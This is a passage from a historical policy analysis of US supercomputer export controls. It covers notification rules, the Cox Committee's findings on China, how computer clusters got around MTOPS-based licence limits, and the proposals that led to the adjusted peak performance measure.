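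A year later, the Wassenaar members agreed to the American figure, which the US government had taken from a forecast about Itanium servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), they raised the common level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the United States put the change into its own rules on 10 December 2003. From then on, American companies could ship computers up to that level to anywhere except embargoed and sanctioned countries without a licence or licence exception.

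## Congress, sales to China and the notification rules

As presidents raised the limits, Congress tried to find out who was buying the computers. The 1998 defence act, passed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the government of many sales in advance and required the president to justify any change in the performance level above which notice was needed. The act helped catch some doubtful sales and delayed several changes, but it did not stop any of the increases. It also wrote MTOPS into statute, which made the measure harder to replace once officials lost faith in it.

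### The sales that provoked Congress

The most serious case involved Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb and Russia still did nuclear weapons research. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the United States had refused several times to approve computer exports to Russia for nuclear-related purposes. Russia then reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at the site.

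On 31 July 1998 the Justice Department announced that IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws. Its fine was $8.5 million, the legal maximum of $500,000 a count. The United States had at first insisted that Russia return the machines. After two years of talks it accepted a compromise, and Russia moved them from the weapons facility to a commercial computing centre that opened in Sarov in October 1999. Investigators were still examining a sale by Silicon Graphics/Convex to Chelyabinsk-70, another Russian weapons laboratory, when the Cox Committee published its report in May 1999.

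The Chinese case began in Hong Kong, where buyers could get faster machines than mainland buyers could without a licence. In December 1996 Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller for the American manufacturer Sun Microsystems, sold a Sun computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer was resold before delivery and went directly to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that it had understood the buyer to be an educational institute in "Wuhan Province", which does not exist; Changsha is in Hunan.

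A Commerce enforcement official, Frank Deliberti, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to get its computer back. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any connection with the armed forces. It then told the embassy that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company that reportedly belonged to the state commission for defence science and industry. It added that Sun had known of Yuanwang's military ties. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army. In both accounts, a computer sold to a civilian research body had gone to a military one. The computer was back in the United States on 6 November 1997, twelve days before the defence act became law.

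Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired a hearing on the controls in September 1998, said Congress had acted because both the Russian and the Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers after the 1996 relaxation (hearing record, Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). The Cox Committee's list of cases supports this for Russia. Its only nuclear case involving China dates from August 1992, more than three years before the relaxation, when a Texas company, New World Transtechnology, illegally sent computers to a nuclear equipment factory. The company received a criminal fine of $10,000.

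The committee's other penalties over China also concerned sales made under the older, stricter rules. Digital Creations, of New Jersey, was fined $800,000 in 1997 for exporting a computer without a licence, which it had admitted in 1994. Compaq paid $55,000 to settle allegations about shipments to several countries in 1992 and 1993. The old rules had not prevented illegal exports but had made them easier to prove. Before 1996 only Japan could receive these machines without an individual licence, so almost any unlicensed shipment was a violation. Afterwards, Commerce had to show that an exporter had misused the licence exception and had known, or had reason to know, that the buyer did military or proliferation work.

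### Ten days to object

Section 1211 of the defence act again let the government review a sale before the computer left the country. Within ten days of an exporter giving notice of a sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, any of the four departments could force a licence application by objecting in writing. The National Security Council told the departments to state whether they feared diversion to a military user or to a user of proliferation concern. A seller who already knew that the customer was military skipped this procedure and applied directly for a licence.

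Exporters sent more than 3,700 notices of planned sales between February 1998 and September 2000. Susan Westin of GAO reported the outcomes at a March 2001 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. After objections, 204 of the notices became licence applications. Officials approved 39 of these with conditions, refused 12 and returned the other 153 without action, so they blocked or delayed about 4.5 percent of the announced sales.

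Commerce and Defense officials cited the low percentage as evidence that the procedure was not useful. But most buyers in tier 3 were presumably ordinary customers, so even good screening would have let nearly all of them through. The procedure's value depended on who the 165 unsuccessful buyers were and what they could have done with the machines. Westin said that the reasons they were unsuccessful included concerns about end users, but that GAO could not judge how significant these cases were, partly because the government had not analysed what such exports meant for national security.

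A Defense Department study of November 1998, summarised by the Cox Committee, found several weaknesses in the notification rules. When the department had no information about a buyer, it assumed that the buyer was legitimate. A foreign buyer could appoint a company in the United States to submit the notice, and that company had to report only what it knew, which might be nothing. The ten-day notice period was too short for checks. A buyer could also give notice of a machine below the 7,000 MTOPS licence limit and later enlarge it with processors below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no notice.

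### The six-month wait

The president could raise the licence limit at once, but the notification level was under tighter control. To raise it, he had to send Congress a report and then wait six months. The report had to cover three matters:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all potential military uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on American national security

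The first change under this procedure took effect too slowly for the computer market. In July 1999 President Clinton announced that the notification level would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS the following January. By October, according to GAO, Motorola was selling a single processor rated at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD one rated at 2,130. Until January, a company exporting a single-processor computer with either chip to a civilian buyer in China had to give notice and wait ten days, and officials were supposed to visit the computer after delivery. The licence limit for the same buyer had meanwhile risen to 12,300 MTOPS.

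| President's report | New notification level (MTOPS) | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 | six months |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 | six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 | six months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 | about 60 days |

Congress loosened its own rules twice. In October 1999 it applied each new notification level to inspections after delivery as well, so officials no longer had to visit every machine above 2,000 MTOPS. In October 2000 it cut its time to review a change in the level from six months to 60 days, according to Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the 2001 hearing. The dates in the table match his account. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the earlier period as 120 days, but that was the notice a president had to give before moving a country out of tier 3.

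The shorter wait left Congress little time to respond. GAO, which by then had a legal duty to assess the president's reports, testified on 15 March 2001 about the increase to 85,000 MTOPS. Thompson believed that Congress would have to act by the next day to stop the change. When the new notification level took effect the following week, it had risen more than fortyfold in 14 months and equalled the licence limit for the first time. Westin had called the lower notification level a "tripwire", but every sale that required notice now also required a licence, so the government no longer got advance notice of sales below the licence limit.

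### The Cox Committee

The House of Representatives set up the Cox Committee in 1998, under Representative Christopher Cox, after allegations that two American satellite companies had passed technology to China while using Chinese rockets. Its mandate also covered computers. Congress passed the 1998 defence act about 18 months before the public version of the committee's report appeared, although McLoughlin and Fergusson present the act as partly a response to the committee.

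The Cox Committee found that Chinese organisations working on missiles, submarines, aircraft and spacecraft had obtained American high-performance computers. It judged that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work and that the Clinton administration had no reliable way of checking how they were used. By 12 November 1998, Commerce had completed one visit to a computer in China and had one more pending. Under the agreement of June 1998, China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that its own ministry carry out the checks, and allowed none once a computer had been in the country for six months. To address part of the problem, Commerce planned to ask exporters to obtain certificates from the Chinese government, but the office that would issue them reportedly had five staff.

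Foreigners could also use fast computers without exporting them. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign visitor counts as an export to the visitor's country. The committee found that foreign nationals at an American national laboratory had used a computer rated well above the controlled level, and that nobody had obtained a licence. The laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS, and Commerce officials could not remember a laboratory ever asking how to.

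The evidence that China was misusing the computers it had bought was weaker than the committee's conclusions suggest. The committee conceded that it had limited information about how China used fast computers for military work, and it relied largely on American practice, China's published military goals and what the machines could do. Its chapter on computers called diversion to unauthorised uses "possible". Yet in a passage that Thompson quoted in 2001, the committee wrote about "the illegal diversion of HPCs for the benefit of the PRC military" as something that was happening. The Changsha case showed that diversion could happen, but a single case, in which Sun got the computer back, is weak evidence of a general practice.

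The committee calculated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996, but 434 of these were machines that exporters had only told Commerce they intended to send. It compared the 434, all from the first nine months of 1998, with about 60 licences approved for China and Hong Kong between January 1992 and September 1997 to show how fast sales had grown. But most machines had needed no licence after January 1996, so the licence count leaves out most of the sales made in 1996 and 1997.

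Sales grew quickly, but the committee's more detailed count suggests that most of the growth was in machines that were about to become commonplace. Of 502 computers that exporters reported sending to China without a licence in the year to September 1998, 302 were rated below 3,000 MTOPS. A year later, a server with two ordinary Pentium processors fell in the same range.

McLoughlin and Fergusson list the committee's four recommendations on computers:

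- a law requiring tests of computers proposed for export that buyers might combine into more powerful systems
- a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies of the threat from computer exports to China
- a law requiring open checks on how China used the machines, with lower limits and refused licences if it did not cooperate
- pressure on other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies towards China

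The Clinton administration agreed that sales to China should be for commercial purposes and that American officials needed to be able to visit licensed machines. It argued that no country, China included, would accept visits without notice, and that inspecting every site regardless of the buyer's business or record would waste effort. Part of the programme went ahead in spring 1999, when the National Security Council had the Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency begin a study of the exports. They had not finished it by November. Congress directed the president to seek a more open inspection agreement with China, but the backlog of visits persisted into 2002.

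### How the presidents answered the three questions

GAO examined the July 1999 report first and judged that Clinton had addressed the first two matters but not the third. On military uses, he concluded that computers at every level served nearly all military purposes, so no limit could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. He justified the new level by arguing that nobody could control computers below it. On national security, he discussed the importance of a strong American computer industry but not what other countries might do with faster machines.

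GAO also questioned whether these machines were as hard to control as Clinton claimed. He had named German and Japanese manufacturers as foreign sources, although both countries had export controls. The Defense Department expected manufacturers to make millions of servers with room for four or eight processors. But an industry study the department had used forecast that about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines would be sold in 2000. GAO asked Commerce to define "widely available" and "controllability". Commerce replied that the terms required judgement, and that it would consider defining them when it worked with Congress on renewing the Export Administration Act.

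Clinton's August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and was also vague about performance. GAO could assign 17 of the 22 to machines of up to 21,000 MTOPS, but for the other five the report gave only a range from 1,000 to 115,000 MTOPS. Again Clinton did not assess what any particular use would mean for American security. He told Congress there was little danger that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries would divert fast computers to military work. Defense officials had based this conclusion on the 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, which had left the question open. The report also omitted India, where GAO had identified organisations that used fast computers for military work and that Commerce listed as a proliferation risk.

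Commerce and Defense argued in 1999 that they had answered the security question, because the most serious risk was that the American computer industry, on which the armed forces relied, would fall behind. GAO accepted that the industry's health mattered to security but pointed out that the act required an assessment of military uses. It also doubted that licences for tier 3 could harm the industry much, because only 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997 had gone there.

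In December 2000, GAO proposed a panel of experts to review the whole system. The Energy Department agreed, but Commerce and Defense considered the panel unnecessary because departments were already studying the question together. GAO asked for details of this work, but neither department supplied any.

Westin told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Clinton's report on the January 2001 increase had again failed to cover all the military uses or assess their effect on security. Defense officials had arrived at the 85,000 MTOPS threshold by projecting what tier 3 countries could build by the end of the year. Each of the increases still took effect. The defense act specified what the president had to report, but a poor report still started the waiting period, and Congress could stop a change only by passing a law within that time.

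### The argument in the Senate

At the 2001 hearing, senators disagreed more about who should bear the risk while nobody had done the analysis than about the facts. Thompson complained that the government was "flying blind". He accepted that MTOPS might be outdated and that everyone might eventually have fast computers, but he thought slowing the process was worthwhile. He asked why, if nothing could be controlled, the government still refused to sell computers to Syria and Libya. He also thought the controls cost industry little, because officials approved more than 90 percent of licence applications above the limit and tier 3 accounted for less than a tenth of foreign sales.

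Senator Robert Bennett replied that factories in France, Germany, Japan and China were making chips as powerful as some that the United States had tried to control. He argued that if American companies lost harmless sales, foreign manufacturers would win them, grow, and then compete in the United States. He cited John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, who had once opposed exporting these machines but had come to fear that the Pentagon might one day depend on a foreign supplier.

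The evidence available in 2001 mostly supported Thompson. American companies still dominated the market, and the State Department told GAO that Japan, the main rival, had reported no sales of such machines to tier 3 in perhaps five years. In 1998 exporters had told GAO they knew of no tier 3 sale lost to a foreign competitor. But Bennett was worried about the future, and these figures could not show whether he was right. Thompson's small numbers also weakened his case a little, because controls that rarely blocked a sale might not be causing much delay.

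Commerce had taken a harder line in 1998. Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the department considered foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept and thought computers were "not a choke point for military production". In its annual report that March, however, Commerce had written that effective controls depended on setting limits above foreign availability.

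### A measure fixed in law

Congress defined the computers covered by the 1998 defence act by their MTOPS rating, so a president could change the threshold but not the unit. This mattered little in 1997, when MTOPS was simply the measure in the regulations. By late 2000, officials considered MTOPS outdated but still had to use it for notices, inspections and reports to Congress. In 2002, Commerce told GAO that only a change in the law could end this requirement.

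Without the act, Commerce would have been free to change the measure used for its licence limits, because it had created those limits by regulation. The act covered only the notification system, but a new measure for licences would have left exporters rating each computer twice, once for licensing and once for notification.

In January 2001, in his last days as president, Clinton proposed ending nearly all controls on computer hardware and relying more on controls over software. He kept the hardware controls because the 1998 act required them, and recommended that the next administration seek repeal of that requirement, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. GAO objected that nobody had yet identified or developed the new software controls.

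The closest attempt at repeal came in May 2003, when the House rejected, by 217 votes to 207, an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2004 that would have removed the 1998 provisions. MTOPS was therefore still in the statute in December 2005, when the Wassenaar members, including the United States, agreed to replace it. A month later McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that Congress might have to approve the new measure before American regulators could use it.

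## Clusters of ordinary computers

A buyer who could not get a licence for one fast computer could buy many slower ones and link them over a network into a cluster that worked on a single problem. Exporters rated each computer separately, so the cluster's combined performance could exceed the licence limit even though none of the purchases needed a licence. In December 2000 GAO concluded that, because of clusters, controls on individual machines could not keep high-performance computing from countries of concern. Some Defense Department officials disagreed, and the dispute was still unresolved when the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002.

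### How a cluster works

American military researchers were combining computers to reach higher speeds in the 1960s, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the practice became common among commercial users in the 1990s. In its 2006 manual, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the usual design as thin servers stacked in a rack, each with two processor chips, joined by an inexpensive network such as Gigabit Ethernet. Each server, or node, is a complete computer with its own memory.

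A node cannot read another node's memory, so the programmer has to divide up both the work and the data. To simulate air flowing around a wing, for example, a program cuts the space into blocks and gives one to each node. Each node calculates what happens in its block over a fraction of a second, then sends the values at the block's edges to the nodes holding the neighbouring blocks, because the air at an edge depends on the air just across it. Once it has received its neighbours' values, it calculates the next fraction of a second.

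Programmers used message-passing libraries, ready-made routines for sending data between nodes and collecting the results, so they did not have to write the network code themselves. The most widely used standard for these libraries, the Message Passing Interface, dates from 1994, and free versions soon followed. The nodes could run Linux, a free operating system that anyone could download.

Free software removed an obstacle that had once looked useful to export officials. In 1994, Goodman, Levin and colleagues thought that the sophisticated software behind parallel machines was still reasonably controllable. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in a February 2000 analysis summarised by GAO that the software needed to join computers into an effective system was widely available. It said that programming a cluster was the same as programming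 most commercial parallel machines, because both used the same system software, and that universities around the world taught the methods.

### Which problems split well

Clusters work best when the nodes need to exchange little data. A code-breaker can give each computer its own share of the possible keys. A weapons designer who repeats a calculation hundreds of times, changing one uncertain value each time, can run each version on a different computer. A hundred computers finish such a job nearly a hundred times as fast as one, and the speed of the network hardly matters.

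A simulation on a grid is harder to split, because the nodes have to exchange data at every step. Take a three-dimensional grid with 200 points on each side, or 8 million in all, and divide it among 64 computers. Each gets a block with 50 points on a side, which contains 125,000 points. In a block in the middle of the grid, 14,408 of those points lie on the surface, and the node has to send their values to its neighbours. Suppose that sending one point takes five times as long as calculating one. The time for each step, measured in point calculations, is then

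125,000 + 5 × 14,408 = 197,040

A single computer would need 8,000,000, so the cluster is about 41 times as fast, although it has 64 times as many processors. Dividing the same grid into smaller blocks puts a larger share of the points on the surface:

| Computers | Points each calculates | Points each sends | Speed gain | Speed gain with a network ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 125,000 | 14,408 | 41 | 61 |
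| 512 | 15,625 | 3,458 | 243 | 461 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 2,168 | 425 | 881 |

With the slow network, 1,000 computers spend more time sending data than calculating and deliver well under half of their combined speed, while with the faster one they deliver 88 percent. These figures omit the short delay before each message starts, which matters more as the blocks shrink. The dedicated parallel machines of the time used special networks to reduce these losses, so the network accounted for much of the difference between such a machine and a cluster built from the same processors.

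Other problems can barely be divided among computers, because each step needs the result of the one before. Members of Commerce's technical advisory committee and a Defense official told GAO that clusters might also be impractical for battlefield tasks that need rapid answers. In his August 2000 report, President Clinton acknowledged that a small number of applications still required traditional computers, but he did not identify them. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe battlefield management as a mixed case. It draws in data from many sources at once, which favours a single large machine, but clusters could do some of the calculation, and ordinary laptops could run these operations in the field.

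### How exporters rated networked machines

The licence limit applied to a computer as the seller shipped it. In the October 2001 edition of *Category 4*, Commerce also controlled two kinds of equipment for building larger systems: circuit assemblies designed to be combined into a machine above the limit, and connecting equipment faster than 1.25 gigabytes per second. But it exempted "network access controllers", which include the network cards in ordinary computers. Gigabit Ethernet, at 0.125 gigabytes per second, ran at only a tenth of the control's threshold anyway. Commerce also controlled the source code of operating systems and compilers specially designed for parallel processing, but Linux was a general-purpose system already on the internet.

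The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how it treated clusters most clearly in 2006, in its manual for adjusted peak performance (APP), the measure that replaced CTP. Exporters had to add together the performance of processors connected by specially designed hardware, such as a manufacturer's own high-speed network, but not of computers connected by common industry-standard networks. The bureau said this was consistent with its past practice under CTP, so the manual's examples also show how clusters had escaped the older limits. APP ratings are in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

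| System | Processors | Connection between nodes | Processors counted | Rating (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of Opteron servers | any number | Gigabit Ethernet | 4 | 0.00624 |
| HP zx6000 cluster | 128 | Myrinet (industry standard) | 2 | 0.0036 |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | Cray's own network | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| IBM Cluster 1600 | 672 | IBM's own switch | 672 | 1.57 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 | InfiniBand and Ethernet (industry standard) | 512 | 0.98 |

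Each Opteron processor in the first cluster runs at 2.6 GHz and completes two operations per cycle, for a peak of 5.2 billion operations per second. The formula counts 30 percent of that for an ordinary processor, which gives 0.00156 WT. A node with four processors therefore rates 0.00624 WT, and adding more nodes does not raise the cluster's rating.

The Cray XT3 also uses Opterons with the same clock rate and output per cycle. Cray connected its 1,024 processors with its own network, so the exporter had to count all of them, and the machine rates about 1.6 WT. An Ethernet cluster with the same number of processors would have 256 nodes and the same theoretical peak, but its rating would be 256 times lower. Cray's network would let a program use more of that peak, but not nearly 256 times more.

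CTP also did not account for clustering. A four-processor Opteron server has eight computing elements, each rated at 2,600 MTOPS if only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic is counted. The formula discounts all but the first, so the server rates 16,250 MTOPS. A cluster of any number of these servers would have had the same rating, under a tenth of the 190,000 MTOPS limit.

The SGI machine had ten times as many processors as the Cray in the example but a lower rating. SGI used its own network to join 512 processors into a node but connected the nodes with standard equipment, so the exporter counted only the largest node. The count depended on whether the network was proprietary, and exporters did not have to measure the network's speed or how well the whole system ran a program.

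Officials had practical reasons for leaving networks out. If exporters had added up the ratings of all networked computers, an office full of personal computers could have counted as a supercomputer. Sellers also could not rate a cluster that did not yet exist, and buyers could link their computers after delivery without the US government noticing. GAO pointed out that multiplying one machine's MTOPS rating by the number of machines ignores the time they take to distribute tasks and exchange results. A cluster's actual performance falls between the rating of one node and the total for all nodes, and it depends on the program being run. The designers of CTP had wanted a rating that was the same for every program.

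The rules on weapons-related end users still applied to each small computer, but a buyer who needed only common personal computers could get them from dealers who had little reason to ask how the machines would be used.

### Clusters above the licence limit

Commerce's technical advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Livermore confirmed this in February 2000. The licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS when the committee reported. Even the limit of 28,000 MTOPS that President Clinton announced in August 2000 was less than half the performance of the fastest of these clusters.

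A single Pentium III Xeon from 1999 was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, so just 55 of them total about 70,000 MTOPS if their ratings are simply added, a method GAO warned against. At that time, a buyer in China could order a one-processor server of this kind without a licence, even for ordinary military use.

Livermore also estimated that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel machines with separate memories, and that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. If performance grew in proportion to the number of computers, a buyer could have made up the difference by tripling that number, for 3.3 to 3.9 times the price of the original computers without the links. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that clusters had dramatically lowered the cost of high performance, so the larger cluster could still have been cheaper than a supercomputer.

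If 70,000 MTOPS was the sum of the processors' ratings, such a cluster might have done only as much work as a dedicated machine with a third of that rating, about 23,000, which is below the August 2000 limit of 28,000. If it was an estimate of effective performance, the cluster was well above the limit. GAO does not explain how the committee calculated the 70,000 figure. Even in the first case, a buyer could pass the limit by adding about a quarter more computers, again assuming that performance grew with size.

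GAO published photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. The second photograph shows that the Indian centre had built a cluster from common parts, but GAO gave no performance figure for it and did not suggest that the centre used it for weapons.

Another Indian facility was more worrying. It advertised a new design that linked clusters of workstations with commercial networking equipment. Commerce had put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that present an unacceptable risk of diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell to it, but it was evidently getting workstations anyway. The Cox Committee had also found that Chinese users were linking less powerful machines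 to gain speed.

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in countries including China and India knew how to build clusters. The laboratory's staff were in contact with builders who were solving the same types of technical problem as the American laboratories. The officials added that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between the processors, disks, network and archive. Computer manufacturers sold software that did this automatically. Without it, staff had to do the work by hand, which took more labour and, GAO wrote in 2002, made the system less reliable. Livermore thought this mattered less in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

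### The warnings of 1994 and 1995

The government had received warnings about linked computers before it relaxed the controls in January 1996. In 1994 a classified government study on computing and weapons of mass destruction predicted that technological advances would seriously weaken export controls on computers by the turn of the century. GAO's one-sentence account of the study does not mention clusters. The forecast was close, as GAO called the control system ineffective in December 2000.

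Goodman and colleagues concluded in a 1995 study that advances in clustering were making high-performance computing harder to control worldwide and would inevitably make the controls less effective. One trend that concerned them was other countries' ability to link individual computers. According to a 1998 GAO report, they also warned in the study that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become "increasingly ineffectual", damage the credibility of export controls and place an unreasonable burden on industry.

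Officials based the 1996 limits on the study's estimate of which individual machines could not be controlled. The study's warning about linked machines was harder to act on, because it implied that even a well-chosen limit would fail, and the limits still applied to individual computers.

Later reviews did not change this. The officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 to assess MTOPS thought it still worked for a single computing element and needed only modest refinements for larger systems. In 1998 GAO recommended further study of the trends, but by December 2000 Commerce still had not assessed what they meant for licensing. Clinton's reports of February and August 2000 said that foreign buyers could build high-performance systems from ordinary workstations, but did not mention that clusters had already passed the new limits. His officials had left clusters out when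 they chose those limits.

### Could a cluster replace a single machine?

The State Department agreed with GAO's 2000 report that clusters had made the control ineffective. In July 2002, in its reply to a draft of GAO's next report, it said that clusters could provide "functionally equivalent" capabilities in the vast majority of applications, except for a few algorithms that ran inefficiently on them. It added that weapons design did not need rapid answers, so the work might only take slightly longer on a cluster. The department also pointed out that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from central mainframes to distributed networks, and that some of the countries subject to the control might be among the most skilled at building clusters.

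According to GAO, a Defense Department study of October 2001 found instead that clusters did not match the overall performance of the stand-alone machines that American companies sold, and that foreign use of clusters did not justify decontrolling every class of high-performance computer.

Within the Defense Department, the offices responsible for science and technology and for technology security policy thought that countries of concern could use commercial equipment to build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, and that this made all the controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration believed these countries still faced significant obstacles and that the controls still worked.

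Much of the disagreement arises because the October 2001 study and the State Department addressed different questions. The study compared clusters with single supercomputers and found, plausibly, that the supercomputers were better. The State Department was considering whether a country without a supercomputer could still do the work with a cluster. Both findings can be true, because a cluster can be much slower than a supercomputer and still be fast enough.

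GAO reported no measurements supporting either department's position. State's "slightly longer" is hard to reconcile with Livermore's estimate, because at a third of the speed a 10-hour run would take 30 hours unless the buyer added more computers. State also conceded that matching a 190,000 MTOPS mainframe directly often required proprietary software and technology. Its argument is strongest for work that divides easily and has no deadline, such as repeated runs of a warhead simulation. The possibility of doing such work on clusters was a serious problem for controls aimed mainly at nuclear weapons.

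The Defense study gives much more support to controls on machines for urgent military operations, and for problems that cannot be split among many computers, than to a limit on every fast computer for the sake of those few uses. A limit on single computers could still have hindered tasks such as defence against anti-ship missiles after clusters had made it easy to evade for other tasks.

GAO cited clusters both against the controls and in favor of them. In 2000 it said clusters made the controls ineffective. In 2002 it objected to the higher limit partly because a country that could buy a single fast machine would avoid the drawbacks of a cluster. The arguments are compatible because a control can fail to keep computing power from a country and still make it more expensive. They lead to different policies, however. By 2000 the limit had largely failed as a way to deny the capability altogether,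 but it still had some value as a way to make the capability slower and more expensive to obtain, and officials needed to estimate how much.

That value was falling. Livermore said in 2000 that building an effective parallel computer from commercial networking equipment was dramatically easier than it had been three years before. The components were also getting faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Sixteen desktops at the top of that range have a combined rating above the 190,000 MTOPS limit, though on an ordinary network they would have performed worse than a single computer with that rating.

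## The change to adjusted peak performance and the fading of the control

By 2000 officials agreed that MTOPS no longer worked, but they did not choose a replacement until December 2005. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), gave vector supercomputers a much higher score than machines of the same peak speed that used ordinary processors. The first APP limit was so high that few exporters needed a licence, and officials have raised it several times since.

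### Ideas for replacing MTOPS

In its December 2000 report, GAO listed twelve ideas that experts in government and industry had suggested for fixing the controls. Nobody had fully worked out whether any of them was practical. Commerce's technical advisory committee had studied three, all new ways to rate a computer.

The simplest alternative to MTOPS was to count processors. Exporters might need a licence for any machine with, say, eight or more, and officials would not have to change the number as chips got faster. Committee members objected that a count was no better than MTOPS as a guide to speed, and that the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. For example, the chip in Sun's T2000 server, which the Bureau of Industry and Security rated in 2006, had eight cores, but they shared one floating-point unit, so the server's peak in 64-bit arithmetic was about a fourteenth of a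 single Opteron core's.

The committee rejected a measure of power consumption that Japan used to judge the environmental effects of computers. The measure related watts per MTOPS to the size of the cabinet, so two equally fast machines could score differently if their cabinets differed in size. Exporters would also have had to keep calculating MTOPS to use it.

The committee viewed Linpack, one of the benchmarks Bell had suggested in 1991, more favorably. It called Linpack an accepted industry standard and recommended more study, perhaps for machines around 100,000 MTOPS. But a Linpack score changes with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the buyer will use. Some company representatives doubted that the industry would ever agree on a benchmark, and expected designers to find ways around any that the government picked.

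Most of the other ideas would have changed what the government controlled:

| Idea | How it would have worked | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | A device on the exported computer reports to the United States | The buyer must cooperate and could tamper with it, and it could not show what the computer was being used for |
| Full capacity | Rate a machine as if every processor slot were full | Buyers could still link machines together or fit faster chips later |
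| Level of clusters | Raise the limit to what clusters could reach, then 50,000–70,000 MTOPS | Officials would have no consistent way to choose the level |
| Networks | Control the switches and cards that link computers | Factories around the world already made them cheaply |
| Software | Restrict military programs, or make them run on only one type of machine | Owners already guarded the sensitive programs, and nobody could control the rest |
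| Memory bandwidth | Control machines by how fast their processors can fetch data | Experts could not agree on definitions, and exporters would need more confidential design data |

Rating machines at full capacity would have closed a gap in the controls. A four-slot server had a rating of 1,283 MTOPS with one Pentium III Xeon and 4,584 MTOPS with four. In 1999 a Chinese military buyer could have ordered the first configuration without a licence but not the second. The Bureau of Industry and Security still rated machines as shipped. If a manufacturer could unlock extra speed for a fee, the exporter left that speed out of the original rating and calculated a new one after the upgrade.

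The Defense Department was interested in memory bandwidth as a way to separate the traditional supercomputers of Cray, NEC and Fujitsu from ordinary machines. Industry experts put the market for these supercomputers at about 300 a year. Adjusted peak performance (APP) later made nearly the same distinction without measuring bandwidth.

The last idea on GAO's list was for the Defense Department to prepare countermeasures on the assumption that rivals would get fast computers, which was not an export control.

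### A limit that would move by itself

Two of the twelve ideas would have tied the limit to an index, so that it rose with the market without a decision on each increase. Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, described a version based on sales. Every six months, or when companies petitioned, the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. The licence limit would then be a multiple of the performance of one such chip.

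An index set at eight times the rating of the fastest mass-market chip would have put the limit between 24,000 and 32,000 MTOPS in August 2000, when that chip rated between 3,000 and 4,000. Officials set the actual limit at 28,000. Once the 6,100 MTOPS chip due that autumn entered mass production, the index would have raised the limit to 48,800 without a presidential announcement.

The index would have differed much more from actual policy in January 2002. The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS was 29 times the rating of one Itanium, because officials had started to treat a 32-processor server as ordinary. Eight times the Itanium's rating would have given a limit of 52,000 MTOPS, and somebody would have had to argue openly for a larger multiple to reach 190,000.

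Under Sandia's plan, a company would also have to sell a set number of a new computer, perhaps 100 or 500, before it could export the machine freely to tiers 2 and 3. Sales in the United States would count, and possibly sales to tier 1 countries too. The 32-processor Itanium server would have failed this test in the first quarter of 2002, when no manufacturer shipped one.

Experts told GAO that the sales data might be unreliable, and some industry representatives doubted that the government could keep up with the market. A government official called the plan flawed because it had no basis in national security. That is true, but officials were already setting limits from company forecasts, which had no better basis, and an index would at least have used actual sales.

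More seriously, a sales index automates only half of the method of Goodman and colleagues. The index tracks the lower bound, which is the performance that buyers can get whatever the government does. Nothing comparable tracks the upper bound, the needs of weapons work, so the index would have kept producing limits even when nothing above them was worth protecting. Congress would also have had to amend the 1998 defence act, which required a presidential report before the notification level changed.

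The other index used the Top 500, a list of the world's most powerful computers that the universities of Tennessee and Mannheim update twice a year. Exporters would need a licence for any computer fast enough to make the list, or to reach the top 250 or 100. Supporters liked that anyone could check the ranking, which came from a public benchmark, and that one or two new chips would not suddenly make the limit obsolete.

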